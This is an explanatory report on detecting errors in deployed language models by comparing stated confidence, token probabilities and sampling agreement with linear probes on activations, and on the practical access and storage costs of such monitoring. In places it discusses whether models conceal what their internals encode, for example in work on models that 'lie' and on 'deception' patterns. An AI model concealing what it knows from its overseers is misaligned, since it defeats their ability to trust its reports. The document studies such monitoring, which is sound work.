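# Monitoring Model Internals Alongside Stated Confidence to Detect Errors in Deployed Language Models

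## Detecting wrong answers while a model is in use

Language models sometimes give wrong answers, and the organisation deploying a model (the deployer) seldom has the right answers to check against. Error detection gives each answer a score for how likely it is to be wrong, so that a person or a second system can recheck the doubtful ones. A deployer can get this score from the model's output by asking the model how confident it is, looking up the probabilities of the words in its answer, or asking the same question several times. Internal monitoring derives the score from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

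Suppose an analyst asks a model how fast a company's revenue grew in the latest year. The company's filing lists revenue of 400 million dollars for 2023, 420 million for 2024 and 462 million for 2025, so the right answer is 42/420, or 10%. If the model divides by the 2025 figure instead, it gets 9.1%, and if it compares 2024 with 2023, it gets 5%. The model would state all three answers equally fluently, so the analyst couldn't easily tell which was right. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026), a study of how to repair wrong answers to financial questions, lists many errors of this kind, including values from the wrong fiscal year or quarter, wrong denominators, wrong units, and one accounting concept used in place of a related one.

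Testing before launch does not solve the problem. A deployer can run the model on 1,000 questions with known answers and learn that it gets 80% right, but that figure does not single out tomorrow's wrong answers. Detection needs a separate score for every answer. The score has to arrive before the analyst acts, and whatever produces it has to manage without the correct answer. (Known answers are still useful beforehand, for building a detector and for checking it.)

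### What a deployer can measure

In the simplest method, the deployer adds a line to the prompt asking the model to state its confidence, either as a percentage or in a phrase such as "fairly confident". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used a variant called P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed the model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability that the model assigned to "true", so the model did not have to write a number itself.

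A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software can record the probability of each token the model chose. One common score averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the answer, and another takes the lowest probability among the tokens in the final figure. Both scores combine uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about its wording. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which express the same answer in different tokens. A model that splits its probability between the two appears unsure by these scores, even though either wording would be acceptable.

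Sampling agreement measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, even if the wording varies. The deployer asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the answers agree in meaning. This works well when the errors differ between runs, but badly when every run makes the same mistake. *FinVeriQA* (2026), a study of AI agents for financial research, tested the latter case by corrupting figures in the evidence. Five samples agreed 55% of the time on clean evidence. On corrupted evidence they agreed 59% of the time and accuracy fell to zero, because all the samples used the same wrong number.

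A confident error is a wrong answer that the output-side signals in use do not flag as doubtful. Such errors can be common. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) used a benchmark of questions about real filings and found that when eight repeat runs all agreed on an answer, it was wrong 15 to 23% of the time.

The table shows each method's timing and computing requirements. The figures for P(True), sampling agreement and the probe follow Wang's set-up, which uses models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. A probe is a small classifier that turns activations into a score.

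| Signal | When the score is ready | Extra cost per answer | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | As the answer appears | None | Own copy of the model, or a provider that returns them |
| Stated confidence | With the answer or just after it | A few tokens, or a second call | Any |
| P(True) | After the answer | One more pass over question, source text and answer | Same as token probabilities |
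| Sampling agreement | When the last repeat finishes | Eight more generations | Any |
| Probe on activations | Before, during or after the answer | One weighted sum of about 4,000 numbers | The model's internals |

A probe appears to take little compute to run, but it needs access to the model's activations. A deployer that uses a model through a provider's interface normally gets only text and perhaps token probabilities, so in practice probes are for those who run the model themselves. Training a probe also requires a set of answers whose correctness is known. A deployer can rank answers by the other signals without such a set, although it will want one to choose a threshold.

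### Where activations come from

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. In every layer, attention heads fetch information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on the result. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds an update to it, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts as an equation, here in words:

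vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + attention update + feed-forward update

The vector for the word "revenue" initially encodes little beyond the word's general meaning. In later layers, attention can add which year and which row of the table the word goes with. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. For each token of an answer, Llama 2 7B produces 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers, about 131,000 numbers in total, but the reader sees only the token. These vectors, one per layer and token, are called activations, or hidden states in many papers.

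A linear probe takes one such vector, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Its builders fit the weights using answers they already know to be right or wrong. The weights define a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the score measures how far the vector lies along it. If wrong answers tend to lie further along than right ones, the probe can rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong. It does this without changing the model. A probe becomes an internal monitor when a deployer runs it on live traffic and sets a threshold that raises an alarm.

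Activations should in principle carry more information than the other signals. The token probabilities depend only on the last layer's vector, and the meaning of an answer depends only on its tokens, so each step can lose information but not add any. Liang and colleagues order the signals this way and illustrate this with a maths question on which a very small model gave the same wrong result in its sampled answers, while its hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty.

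A sceptic could give this argument limited weight, because a vector may contain information that a weighted sum trained on a few thousand examples cannot extract. The argument also does not cover stated confidence. When a model answers a follow-up question about its own answer, it does new computation on text that now includes that answer, and it may reach a result that the earlier vectors did not contain in any usable form.

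A successful probe shows that a network contains certain information, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, caution against inferring too much from that alone. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compares a probe to a stethoscope, which picks up sounds from outside whether or not the patient can hear them. A deployer who only wants to catch errors doesn't need to know whether the model itself has access to what the probe reads, as long as the pattern continues to predict errors.

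### How to judge a score

Suppose the filings model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, so the base rate of errors is 20%. Reviewers have time to check 150 answers, so the monitor can send 15% of answers for review, which is called the flag rate. If reviewers picked 150 answers at random, they would find about 30 errors. If they used a decent score to pick the 150 answers most likely to be wrong, they might find 90, which is 60% of the answers they checked and 45% of all the errors.

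The share of flags that are real errors depends heavily on the base rate of errors. Suppose the monitor is used at the same threshold on a model that makes only 20 errors in 1,000 answers. If, as before, it catches 45% of errors and raises a false alarm on 7.5% of right answers (previously 60 of 800), it will catch 9 errors and raise about 74 false alarms. About one flag in nine will be a real error, and reviewers may well stop reading the flags.

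AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures only how well a score ranks answers. It is the probability that the score rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, with ties counting half. Suppose two wrong answers have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of a wrong and a right answer, five are in the correct order. The exception is the wrong answer at 0.4 paired with the right one at 0.6, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Because AUROC compares wrong answers with right ones pair by pair, it does not change with the base rate, and it would be identical for the two models in the previous paragraph.

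Calibration is the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often its answers are right. If a model gives a 90% probability to each of 100 answers and 90 are right, those answers are well calibrated. If only 70 are right, the gap between stated probability and accuracy is 20 points. Expected calibration error groups answers into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If the model with the 20-point gap also gives 60% to another 100 answers and 60 are right, the second bin has no gap and the average is 10 points.

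Good calibration alone does little to help a deployer find wrong answers. If the model gives 80% confidence for each of the same 1,000 answers and 800 are right, its calibration is perfect. But because every answer has the same score, AUROC is 0.5, and reviewers who use the scores to decide which answers to check would do no better than choosing at random. Suppose instead that the model gives 95% for 500 answers, of which 475 are right, and 65% for the other 500, of which 325 are right. Calibration is still perfect and overall accuracy is still 80%, but AUROC rises to 0.73, and the 500 lower-scored answers contain 175 of the 200 errors.

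What the second score has and the first lacks is resolution, the extent to which a score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its calibration. To compute it, one groups the answers by score, takes the distance between each group's share of right answers and the overall share, squares it, and averages over all answers. For the constant 80% the result is zero. For the split score both groups lie 15 points from the average, and the result is 0.15², or 0.0225. Resolution is one part of the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better:

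Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty here is the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones. In both cases it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and miscalibration is zero. The constant score therefore gets 0.16 and the split score 0.1375.

Real models can come close to the constant forecast. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three signals from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Stated confidence, after recalibration, had an expected calibration error of 0.037, about half the 0.070 of sampling agreement. Its resolution was also half as large, at 0.032 against 0.064, while a probe trained to predict disagreement among samples had a resolution of 0.052. A deployer who chose by calibration error would have picked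 the signal that was worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor resolution, because a sample of graded answers is enough to map old scores to observed frequencies, but no such mapping can separate answers that all have the same score.

### Asking the model and reading its activations

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the linear probe to study what a network's layers do. Over the next few years, as Barez and colleagues recount, researchers used probes to find syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length in activations. Researchers then studied whether models can recognise their own errors. Besides testing P(True), Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before any answer was given, the probability that they would answer a question correctly.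 This probability was called P(IK), for "I know". A 52-billion-parameter model trained to do this on trivia questions reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a story-completion task. This method fine-tuned the whole model, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, worked without changing the models. They gave two models about 6,000 true and false sentences and trained a small neural network, more flexible than a linear probe, on the activations of one layer. On topics absent from its training, it labelled 71% of sentences correctly with the weaker model, OPT-6.7B, and 83% with Llama 2 7B. Prompting OPT-6.7B to judge the sentences itself gave at most 56% accuracy.

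Part of that gap probably reflects how bad OPT-6.7B was at answering questions, so it is weaker evidence for reading a model's internals over asking it than it first appears. Azaria and Mitchell also collected 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written itself. Their classifier reached at most 71% accuracy on these, after they had tuned its threshold on some of the sentences. GPT-4 reached 84% when they asked it about the sentences directly. This doesn't test self-knowledge, because GPT-4 was judging another model's sentences, but it does suggest that a probe can add less when the model being asked is better.

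Newer results leave a similar doubt. Kirin read the activations of a 2.6-billion-parameter model over its first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, before it had stated any answer. It predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. On a second set of puzzles, however, token probabilities combined with a few simple facts about the question did about as well as the activations, so much of the probe's success may come from recognising hard questions. Difficulty doesn't explain all of it, because between a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time.

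A deployer who already has signals from the model's outputs, or could easily get them, needs to know when a probe that reads activations will catch errors that asking the model would miss. Showing that the probe beats chance or one weak baseline is not enough to justify using it.

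## Why stated confidence and internal state can disagree

If a model's stated confidence reflected everything in its activations that bears on whether its answer is right, a probe would catch no errors that asking the model would miss. Experiments on open models suggest that stated confidence reflects only some of this information. It is harder to tell how much is left out, because part of the gap comes from how researchers measured it.

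### How a model arrives at a confidence report

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google DeepMind, where they work, produces its stated confidence. They showed the model a general-knowledge question from the TriviaQA benchmark and the answer it had given earlier. The prompt continued with a line break, instructions to pick one of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a colon, after which the model wrote its choice. They asked whether the model computes its confidence only at the colon or has already stored an assessment by then.

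The line break between the answer and the request for a rating is a good place to look for a stored assessment. Attention reaches only earlier tokens, so the vector there can reflect the question and the answer but not the request. If the vector contains an assessment, the model computed it independently of the request.

The researchers changed the model's activations to see how its confidence rating would respond. They took the 25 answers that the model had rated most confidently and the 25 it had rated least confidently, all of them correct, and computed the difference between the two groups' average activations. Adding a small multiple of this difference at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect was largest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. The same change at the colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, which suggests that the assessment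 forms at the line break and reaches the colon later. Changing the activations at the token right after the line break had no effect.

To test whether the line-break vector carries confidence or only the content of the answer, the researchers took the vector from an answer with a low rating and put it into the run for a different question, where the model had rated its answer highly. The stated confidence fell, even though the text of the question and answer had not changed. Swaps between two highly rated answers disturbed the rating much less, so the vector seems to carry confidence itself.

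They also blocked attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. When the colon could not attend to the question or the answer, the digit changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control condition. When the colon could not attend to the line break, the digit changed in about 21%. The model seems mostly to retrieve an assessment it has already computed.

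This is probably not the only route. When the researchers scrambled the answer and restored just the line-break vector in layer 25, they recovered only about 24% of the lost confidence. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering, wiping out the line-break vector had no effect, apparently because the end of the reasoning text held the same information. The researchers also kept the wording of each prompt fixed, and Ghosh and colleagues note that stated confidence is sensitive to wording.

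### Confidence from producing an answer and from checking it

In decision neuroscience, first-order confidence is the strength of the signal that produced the answer, while second-order confidence comes from a separate evaluation of the finished answer.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.4. It writes "Sydney", with a first-order confidence of 0.5. This confidence cannot reveal the mistake, because it comes from the same probabilities that led the model to choose Sydney. A second-order evaluation starts from the question and the completed answer, and may rate Sydney at 0.3 and Canberra higher. This is a bit like failing to recall a name but recognising that a suggested one is wrong.

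On this theory, a purely first-order system cannot detect its own errors. That is true for a single question in isolation, but a deployer who compares many answers can still catch errors by flagging those with the lowest token probabilities, such as an answer at 0.5 when another is at 0.95.

Gemma's stated confidence looks mostly second-order, meaning that it draws on more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues summarised those probabilities in six ways, including the average and the lowest value, and together these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Interfering with the token just before the answer, whose vector directly produces the answer's first token, had no effect on stated confidence.

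Given the same preceding text, a transformer computes the same vector at the line break whether it wrote the answer or someone pasted it in. The researchers relied on this when they fed the answers back to the model. Calling the evaluation "second-order" therefore should not suggest that the model retains a record of how it came up with the answer. The evaluation measures how well an answer fits a question.

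### What happens when a model checks its own answers

A follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), tested how well this evaluation picks up errors. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, 75.5% of them correctly, and stated its confidence in each answer. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for token probabilities. In a separate run, the researchers showed the model each of its answers and asked whether it was correct, allowing only Y or N as a reply. The model accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones.

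A deployer could make some use of these verdicts. At those rates, the model rejects about 110 of some 5,460 right answers and about 565 of some 1,770 wrong ones. Around five in six rejected answers are therefore wrong, but the model does not reject the other two-thirds of the wrong answers.

On a subset of 1,929 questions, the model rejected most wrong answers written by GPT-4o. It accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of those unrelated to the question, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers. A model probably has trouble rejecting its own errors because it checks them with much the same knowledge that produced them, so a wrong answer it rated highest during generation will often still rate highly afterwards.

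The researchers then trained a linear probe on the line-break activations to predict the model's Y or N. When tested only on the wrong answers, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.958. The best baseline, which combined stated confidence with token probabilities, reached 0.715. The difference was similar for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, at 0.917 against 0.646.

The probe predicts the model's own verdict on an answer, not whether the answer is correct. Every answer in this comparison is wrong, so the 0.958 cannot measure how well activations separate right answers from wrong ones. It therefore does not show that the probe finds errors better than stated confidence does. If the model is about to accept a wrong answer, an accurate probe of this kind will score the answer as acceptable too. A deployer who used it as an error detector would miss roughly the same two-thirds of errors that the model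 misses.

Across all the answers, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the model's verdict (how far its probability for Y exceeded that for N, on a log scale), 0.60 with stated confidence, and only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. A deployer could get most of the information in the probe's score by making a second call to ask the model for its verdict.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is "a partial, lossy readout of a richer internal signal". The result supports a narrow version of this claim, since the rating leaves out much of the information in the activations about the coming verdict. But the comparison favours the probe, because it read activations from the same run that produced the verdict, while the stated confidence came from an earlier run with a different prompt. In the earlier experiments, Gemma's ratings of the same questions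 under two such prompts correlated at only 0.63. Some of the gap between 0.958 and 0.715 may therefore come from variation between runs.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the two more directly by looking for each in the activations of three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked a model each question 50 times to measure how often it answered correctly, and trained a linear probe to predict this rate from its activations before it began to answer. They trained a second linear probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. Both probes worked. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, the first probe explained 55% of the variance in accuracy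 on new questions, and the second explained 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

The researchers compared the two probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the directions for accuracy and stated confidence are barely more aligned than random ones.

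Perpendicular directions can still give correlated scores, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Miao and Ungar therefore found ten directions each for accuracy and stated confidence, and deleted one set at a time. The two properties are largely separate, with some overlap. A probe for stated confidence kept 96 to 99% of its explanatory power without the accuracy directions, and a probe for accuracy kept 72 to 96% without the confidence directions.

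Miao and Ungar also compared asking the model only to rate its confidence with asking for a rating and a solution in the same prompt. This time they computed each direction as a difference between averages, such as the average activation on high-confidence questions minus the average on low-confidence ones. When the model gave only a rating, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions rose to 0.26. When it gave both, the cosine fell as low as −0.63 in one layer, where the direction of high confidence pointed partly towards low accuracy. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model treats signs of effort as signs of competence.

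The name is broader than the experiment supports. In the joint prompt, the researchers asked the model for its rating first and its working afterwards, and they recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written either. The disturbance must therefore come from the instruction to solve the problem, not from any written reasoning. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a model reasons first and then rates the result, which is the more usual order in practice, but it does give a reason to request the rating in a separate call.

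These findings seem to conflict with the evidence from Gemma, whose stated confidence was clearly related to accuracy. The timing of the request may explain much of the difference. Gemma rated a finished answer, while Miao and Ungar's models rated their chances of answering correctly before they tried. Their models were also smaller, and the figures for the angles come from a base model.

### Why a probe can do better than the report

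When a probe predicts errors better than stated confidence does, the model may be concealing information that its internal state contains. Alternatively, some of that information may be lost when the model states its confidence, or the probe may have been better trained to predict errors. A single AUROC can't distinguish between these explanations, and more than one may apply.

Azaria and Mitchell's title, "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", suggests concealment. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Cognitive Dissonance* on two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They compared each model's probabilities for possible answers with the outputs of a linear probe, and sorted the disagreements into three types. They used "deception" only for cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, without implying intent. In "confabulation",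 the model was confidently wrong and the probe was uncertain. In "heterogeneity", the probe and the model were each more accurate on different questions.

Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. The "deception" pattern was common on only one of three datasets, a set of true and false claims called CREAK, where the probe also made many mistakes. GPT-J's answers on CREAK were only 50.4% correct, about the same as guessing, compared with 71.0% for the probe. The model could have been hiding the truth, or it could have misunderstood the prompt, and Liu and colleagues thought that better prompts probably existed.

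Later work found stronger evidence that models contain knowledge they don't express. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact using pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question. Knowledge is the share of these pairs in which a given score ranks the right answer higher, much like AUROC within a single question. A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its activations ranks the answers better than every score computed from its output probabilities.

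One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW also has an engine called the B58. Matching each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and its answer probabilities put only three of the eight pairs in the correct order. P(True), a score based on having the model verify each candidate, ordered five pairs correctly, and a linear probe ordered all eight.

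The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions. Across three models, they measured an average of 40% more knowledge with the probe than with the best output-side score. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. A smaller test on Qwen3-32B found a gap of 12.5%. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added that answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The probe could not have learned these facts in training, because no person, company or work in its training questions appeared in the test.

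These results don't require a model to be withholding anything. P(True) beat the answer probabilities in every setting, so asking differently recovered part of the "hidden" knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues also left stated confidence out of the main comparison because it had done badly in early trials, so the 40% figure doesn't measure the gap between a probe and stated confidence.

Nor does ranking the candidates for one question amount to detecting errors across many. In the Volvo example the probe put "Volvo Buses" first with a score of just 0.465. A monitor that flagged everything below 0.5 would have flagged the right answer. (A monitor has an easier task in another respect, since it can recognise a wrong answer without being able to pick out the right one.)

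More of the evidence fits the idea that information is lost when a model states its confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that state nearly maximal confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. On the same questions, probes reach AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8. Like Miao and Ungar, the paper attributes this gap to the models' failure to report a signal they have. But a simple measure of the spread of the token probabilities also did much better than stated confidence, so a deployer with access to those probabilities could recover some of the lost information without a probe.

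*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that a probe could tell when a model was working from corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence depended on whether the final answer looked plausible. If ordinary mistakes behave the same way, the analyst's wrong growth figure of 9.1% would get a high stated confidence because it is a believable number.

If the information is present but the model doesn't report it, one remedy is to change what the model reports. Miao and Ungar used their accuracy probe to estimate each question's chance of success, then adjusted activations until the model stated a matching number. On maths problems, this cut the expected calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B from 14.9 to 3.7 points. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) instead trains reasoning models to state a calibrated probe's score, so the deployer can remove the probe after training. Both methods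 show that a model can relay a score supplied by a probe, but not that the original model could have worked out and reported the score unaided.

One explanation is that the probe was trained on thousands of graded answers, while the model was not. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL itself on questions with known answers, its direct answers outperformed the probe's by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets and trailed by 1.7 on the third. This suggests that much of the probe's original lead came from training.

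A trained predictor may also succeed by recognising hard questions, as Kirin's probe may have done. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a model's stated rating of whether it would know an answer predicted its failures no better than chance, while a probe could predict them. Sampling and P(True) predicted them better than the probe did, and in the Chinese part of the study, four simple measures of an item's difficulty beat the probes.

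In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise the same problem for claims that models can observe their own internal states. In one earlier test, researchers labelled sentences according to a model's activations, showed the model some examples, and had it predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a classifier did about as well as the model using only the input word vectors, before the model had processed them. In a control that removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell close to what they would get by always giving the most common label.

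In another test, researchers asked models whether someone had tampered with their activations. Llama 3.1 70B often reported tampering when it had occurred, but it also did so when the researchers had only added odd instructions to the prompt. When they offered "altered prompt" as a separate option, the model did little better than chance. It seems to have detected that something was unusual, but not whether the change was in its activations or its prompt.

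Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires a process that examines the model's own computation, and that only evidence about mechanisms could establish this. The swap and blocking experiments on Gemma provide such evidence. They show that a separate evaluation feeds the report, but it evaluates the written answer rather than the computation that produced it.

These explanations call for different remedies from a deployer. If the model conceals information, better prompts might never reveal it, and reading the activations would be hard to replace. If information is lost when the model states its confidence, a different prompt, a verification call or further training might recover it. If the probe does better because it was trained on graded answers, the same answers could train a simple classifier on token probabilities and stated confidence. That would be worth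 trying before building anything that needs access to the model's internals.

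## Finding out whether activations can be read

A deployer can use a probe only if it, or someone acting for it, can read the model's activations. Whether they can depends mostly on how the deployer gets the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model and read everything it computes. Providers of closed models keep the weights private, and customers send questions through an interface and get back only what the provider chooses to return.

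| Access | What the deployer receives | Error signals it can use | Who could run a probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed model, text only | The answer | Stated confidence, sampling agreement | The provider |
| Closed model with token probabilities | The answer and the probabilities of its tokens | The same, plus token probabilities and P(True) | The provider |
| Closed model with a provider-run probe | The answer, unless the provider blocks it | The same as without the probe, unless the provider returns its score | The provider |
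| Open weights on another company's servers | The answer, often with token probabilities | All output-side signals, plus activations recomputed on a private copy | The host, or the deployer on its own copy |
| Open weights on the deployer's machines | Everything the model computes | All | The deployer |

### What closed models return

At the end of 2025, the general interfaces of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not return activations or the scores of internal probes. Some could return token probabilities, through a setting usually called "logprobs". OpenAI's interface could return the log-probability of each token in an answer and of up to 20 alternatives, but for GPT-5.2 only with reasoning switched off. Google's Gemini interface had a similar setting that some of its models supported, and Anthropic's interface for Claude had none. Support differs between models from the same provider and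 can change with a release, so a deployer should send one request to the exact model it plans to use, with the setting on, and check what comes back.

Having to switch reasoning off is a drawback, because a model often answers more accurately when it works through a calculation first. Token probabilities are also less informative to a deployer after written reasoning. Once a model has written that growth was 42/462, the digits of "9.1%" follow almost automatically, so the model gives them a high probability even though the denominator is wrong.

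Some providers also sell embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text for search and are easy to confuse with activations. Embeddings normally come from a separate model and contain no information about what the answering model computed.

A deployer that can see only text can ask the model to state its confidence, repeat the question, or have a second model judge the answer. It can also add software that checks prompts and responses. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents a system for running probes on live traffic, gives two examples: Llama Guard, a language model that sorts prompts and responses into hazard categories, and NeMo Guardrails, which wraps a model in programmable rules. Both work with any model, including closed ones. But Llama Guard's hazard categories don't cover errors such as a growth rate calculated from the wrong fiscal year, and a programmed rule would catch that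 mistake only if someone had anticipated it.

### Open weights on another company's servers

Many deployers pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model. The host normally returns only text and perhaps token probabilities, but the deployer can still read the activations by running the question and the finished answer through its own copy of the model. This works because a transformer computes the same vectors for a text whether it generated the text or received it as input.

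This replay is much faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the tokens of a known text in parallel. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, two for each parameter. Replaying a 20,000-token extract from a filing with a 500-token answer therefore takes about 330 trillion operations, or roughly one second on a processor that sustains 300 trillion a second. The deployer needs hardware that can hold the model, but can run the replay overnight, or only for answers that matter.

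The replay has to reproduce the original text exactly, including the system prompt, any formatting tokens the host adds, and any reasoning the model wrote before its answer. Hosts sometimes run weights compressed to lower precision, which produce slightly different activations. If the host returns token probabilities, the deployer can compare them with those from its own copy. Large differences mean the host and the deployer are not running the same model on the same text.

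Replay does not work for closed models, since the deployer has no copy to run. Passing a closed model's answer through an open model gives only the open model's activations. The deployer may still be able to use those to judge the answer, but not to learn how the closed model arrived at it.

### Reading activations from serving software

A deployer running a model on its own machines can easily read activations if it handles one question at a time. The Transformers library, which many researchers use, has a setting called output_hidden_states that returns the vectors of every layer. *The cognitive companion* (2026), a study of monitoring AI agents for reasoning failures, used this setting with Google's Gemma 4 E4B. Its probe read vectors from the same run that produced the text, so it needed no second call to a model.

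To serve many users at once, deployers usually run faster programs such as vLLM or SGLang, which make activations harder to access. According to *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which introduces an open-source plug-in for vLLM, the standard package supports neither reading nor changing important internal states. *Undercurrent* (November 2026) reports that both programs' extension points give a plug-in only the final logits (the scores for each vocabulary token after the last layer) and no way for a probe to follow an individual request through the layers. SGLang can return hidden states with the response, which is useful for collecting training data, but a live monitor that relied on this option would have to send thousands of numbers to another program to get a single score.

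The main difficulty is that these programs process many requests together, in batches that change at every step. Suppose request A arrives with a prompt of 200 tokens while B and C are partway through their answers. The software stacks their vectors into one table with 202 rows, 200 for A and one each for B and C. By the next step, B has finished, A has begun its answer, and a new request D has arrived with 50 tokens. The table now has 52 rows, and nothing in a row identifies the request it came from. *Undercurrent* therefore treats capture as correct only if the monitor recovers the request and token position for every row. A monitor that matches rows to the wrong requests can attach one user's score to another user's answer without any visible error.

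The software can also skip computing activations that a probe needs. When two prompts begin with the same text, vLLM can reuse stored results for the shared part, so it never computes the activations there for the second request. This would not affect a probe that reads the last token of the answer, but a probe that averages over the whole prompt would give a different score depending on what other users had recently asked.

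Activations are also harder to read in large models, because these models have to be split across several graphics processors (GPUs). *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that earlier tools for reading and steering activations were largely incompatible with realistic use of models above 10 billion parameters. Its own system captures activations during the normal run of a model split across GPUs, but it records them at a batch size of one, meaning one request at a time. A deployer serving many simultaneous users with a large model also needs a way to capture activations when requests are processed in batches.

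Demand for monitors is one reason the tools will probably improve. Another is that hidden states also help to make models faster, as *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) points out. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them. EAGLE-3 makes these predictions from the large model's internal features, and later work has trained draft models on exported hidden states. Faster generation saves money for anyone who sells model access, so the developers of serving software have a commercial reason to support exporting hidden states.

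For now, a deployer who wants to try a probe could use a plug-in that captures activations from a few chosen layers. *vLLM Hook v1* suggests using these activations as input for probes that detect hallucinations (fabricated statements). The deployer could also leave the serving software alone and replay finished answers. I expect replay to be the better starting point for most deployers, since it lets them find out whether a probe works before they change a live system.

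### What access costs

Running a linear probe takes almost no compute, but keeping the activations can take a lot of storage. Each of Gemma 4 E4B's 42 layers produces a vector of 2,560 numbers per token, for a total of 107,520. At two bytes per number, that is about 215 kilobytes per token, compared with perhaps four bytes for the token's text. The table below applies this to the filings example, with 10,000 answers a day.

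| What the deployer keeps | Per answer | Per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All layers, prompt of 20,000 tokens and answer of 500 | 4.4 GB | 44 TB |
| All layers, answer only | 108 MB | 1.1 TB |
| One layer, answer only | 2.6 MB | 26 GB |
| One layer, one token | 5 KB | 51 MB |
| Probe score only | A few bytes | Under 1 MB |

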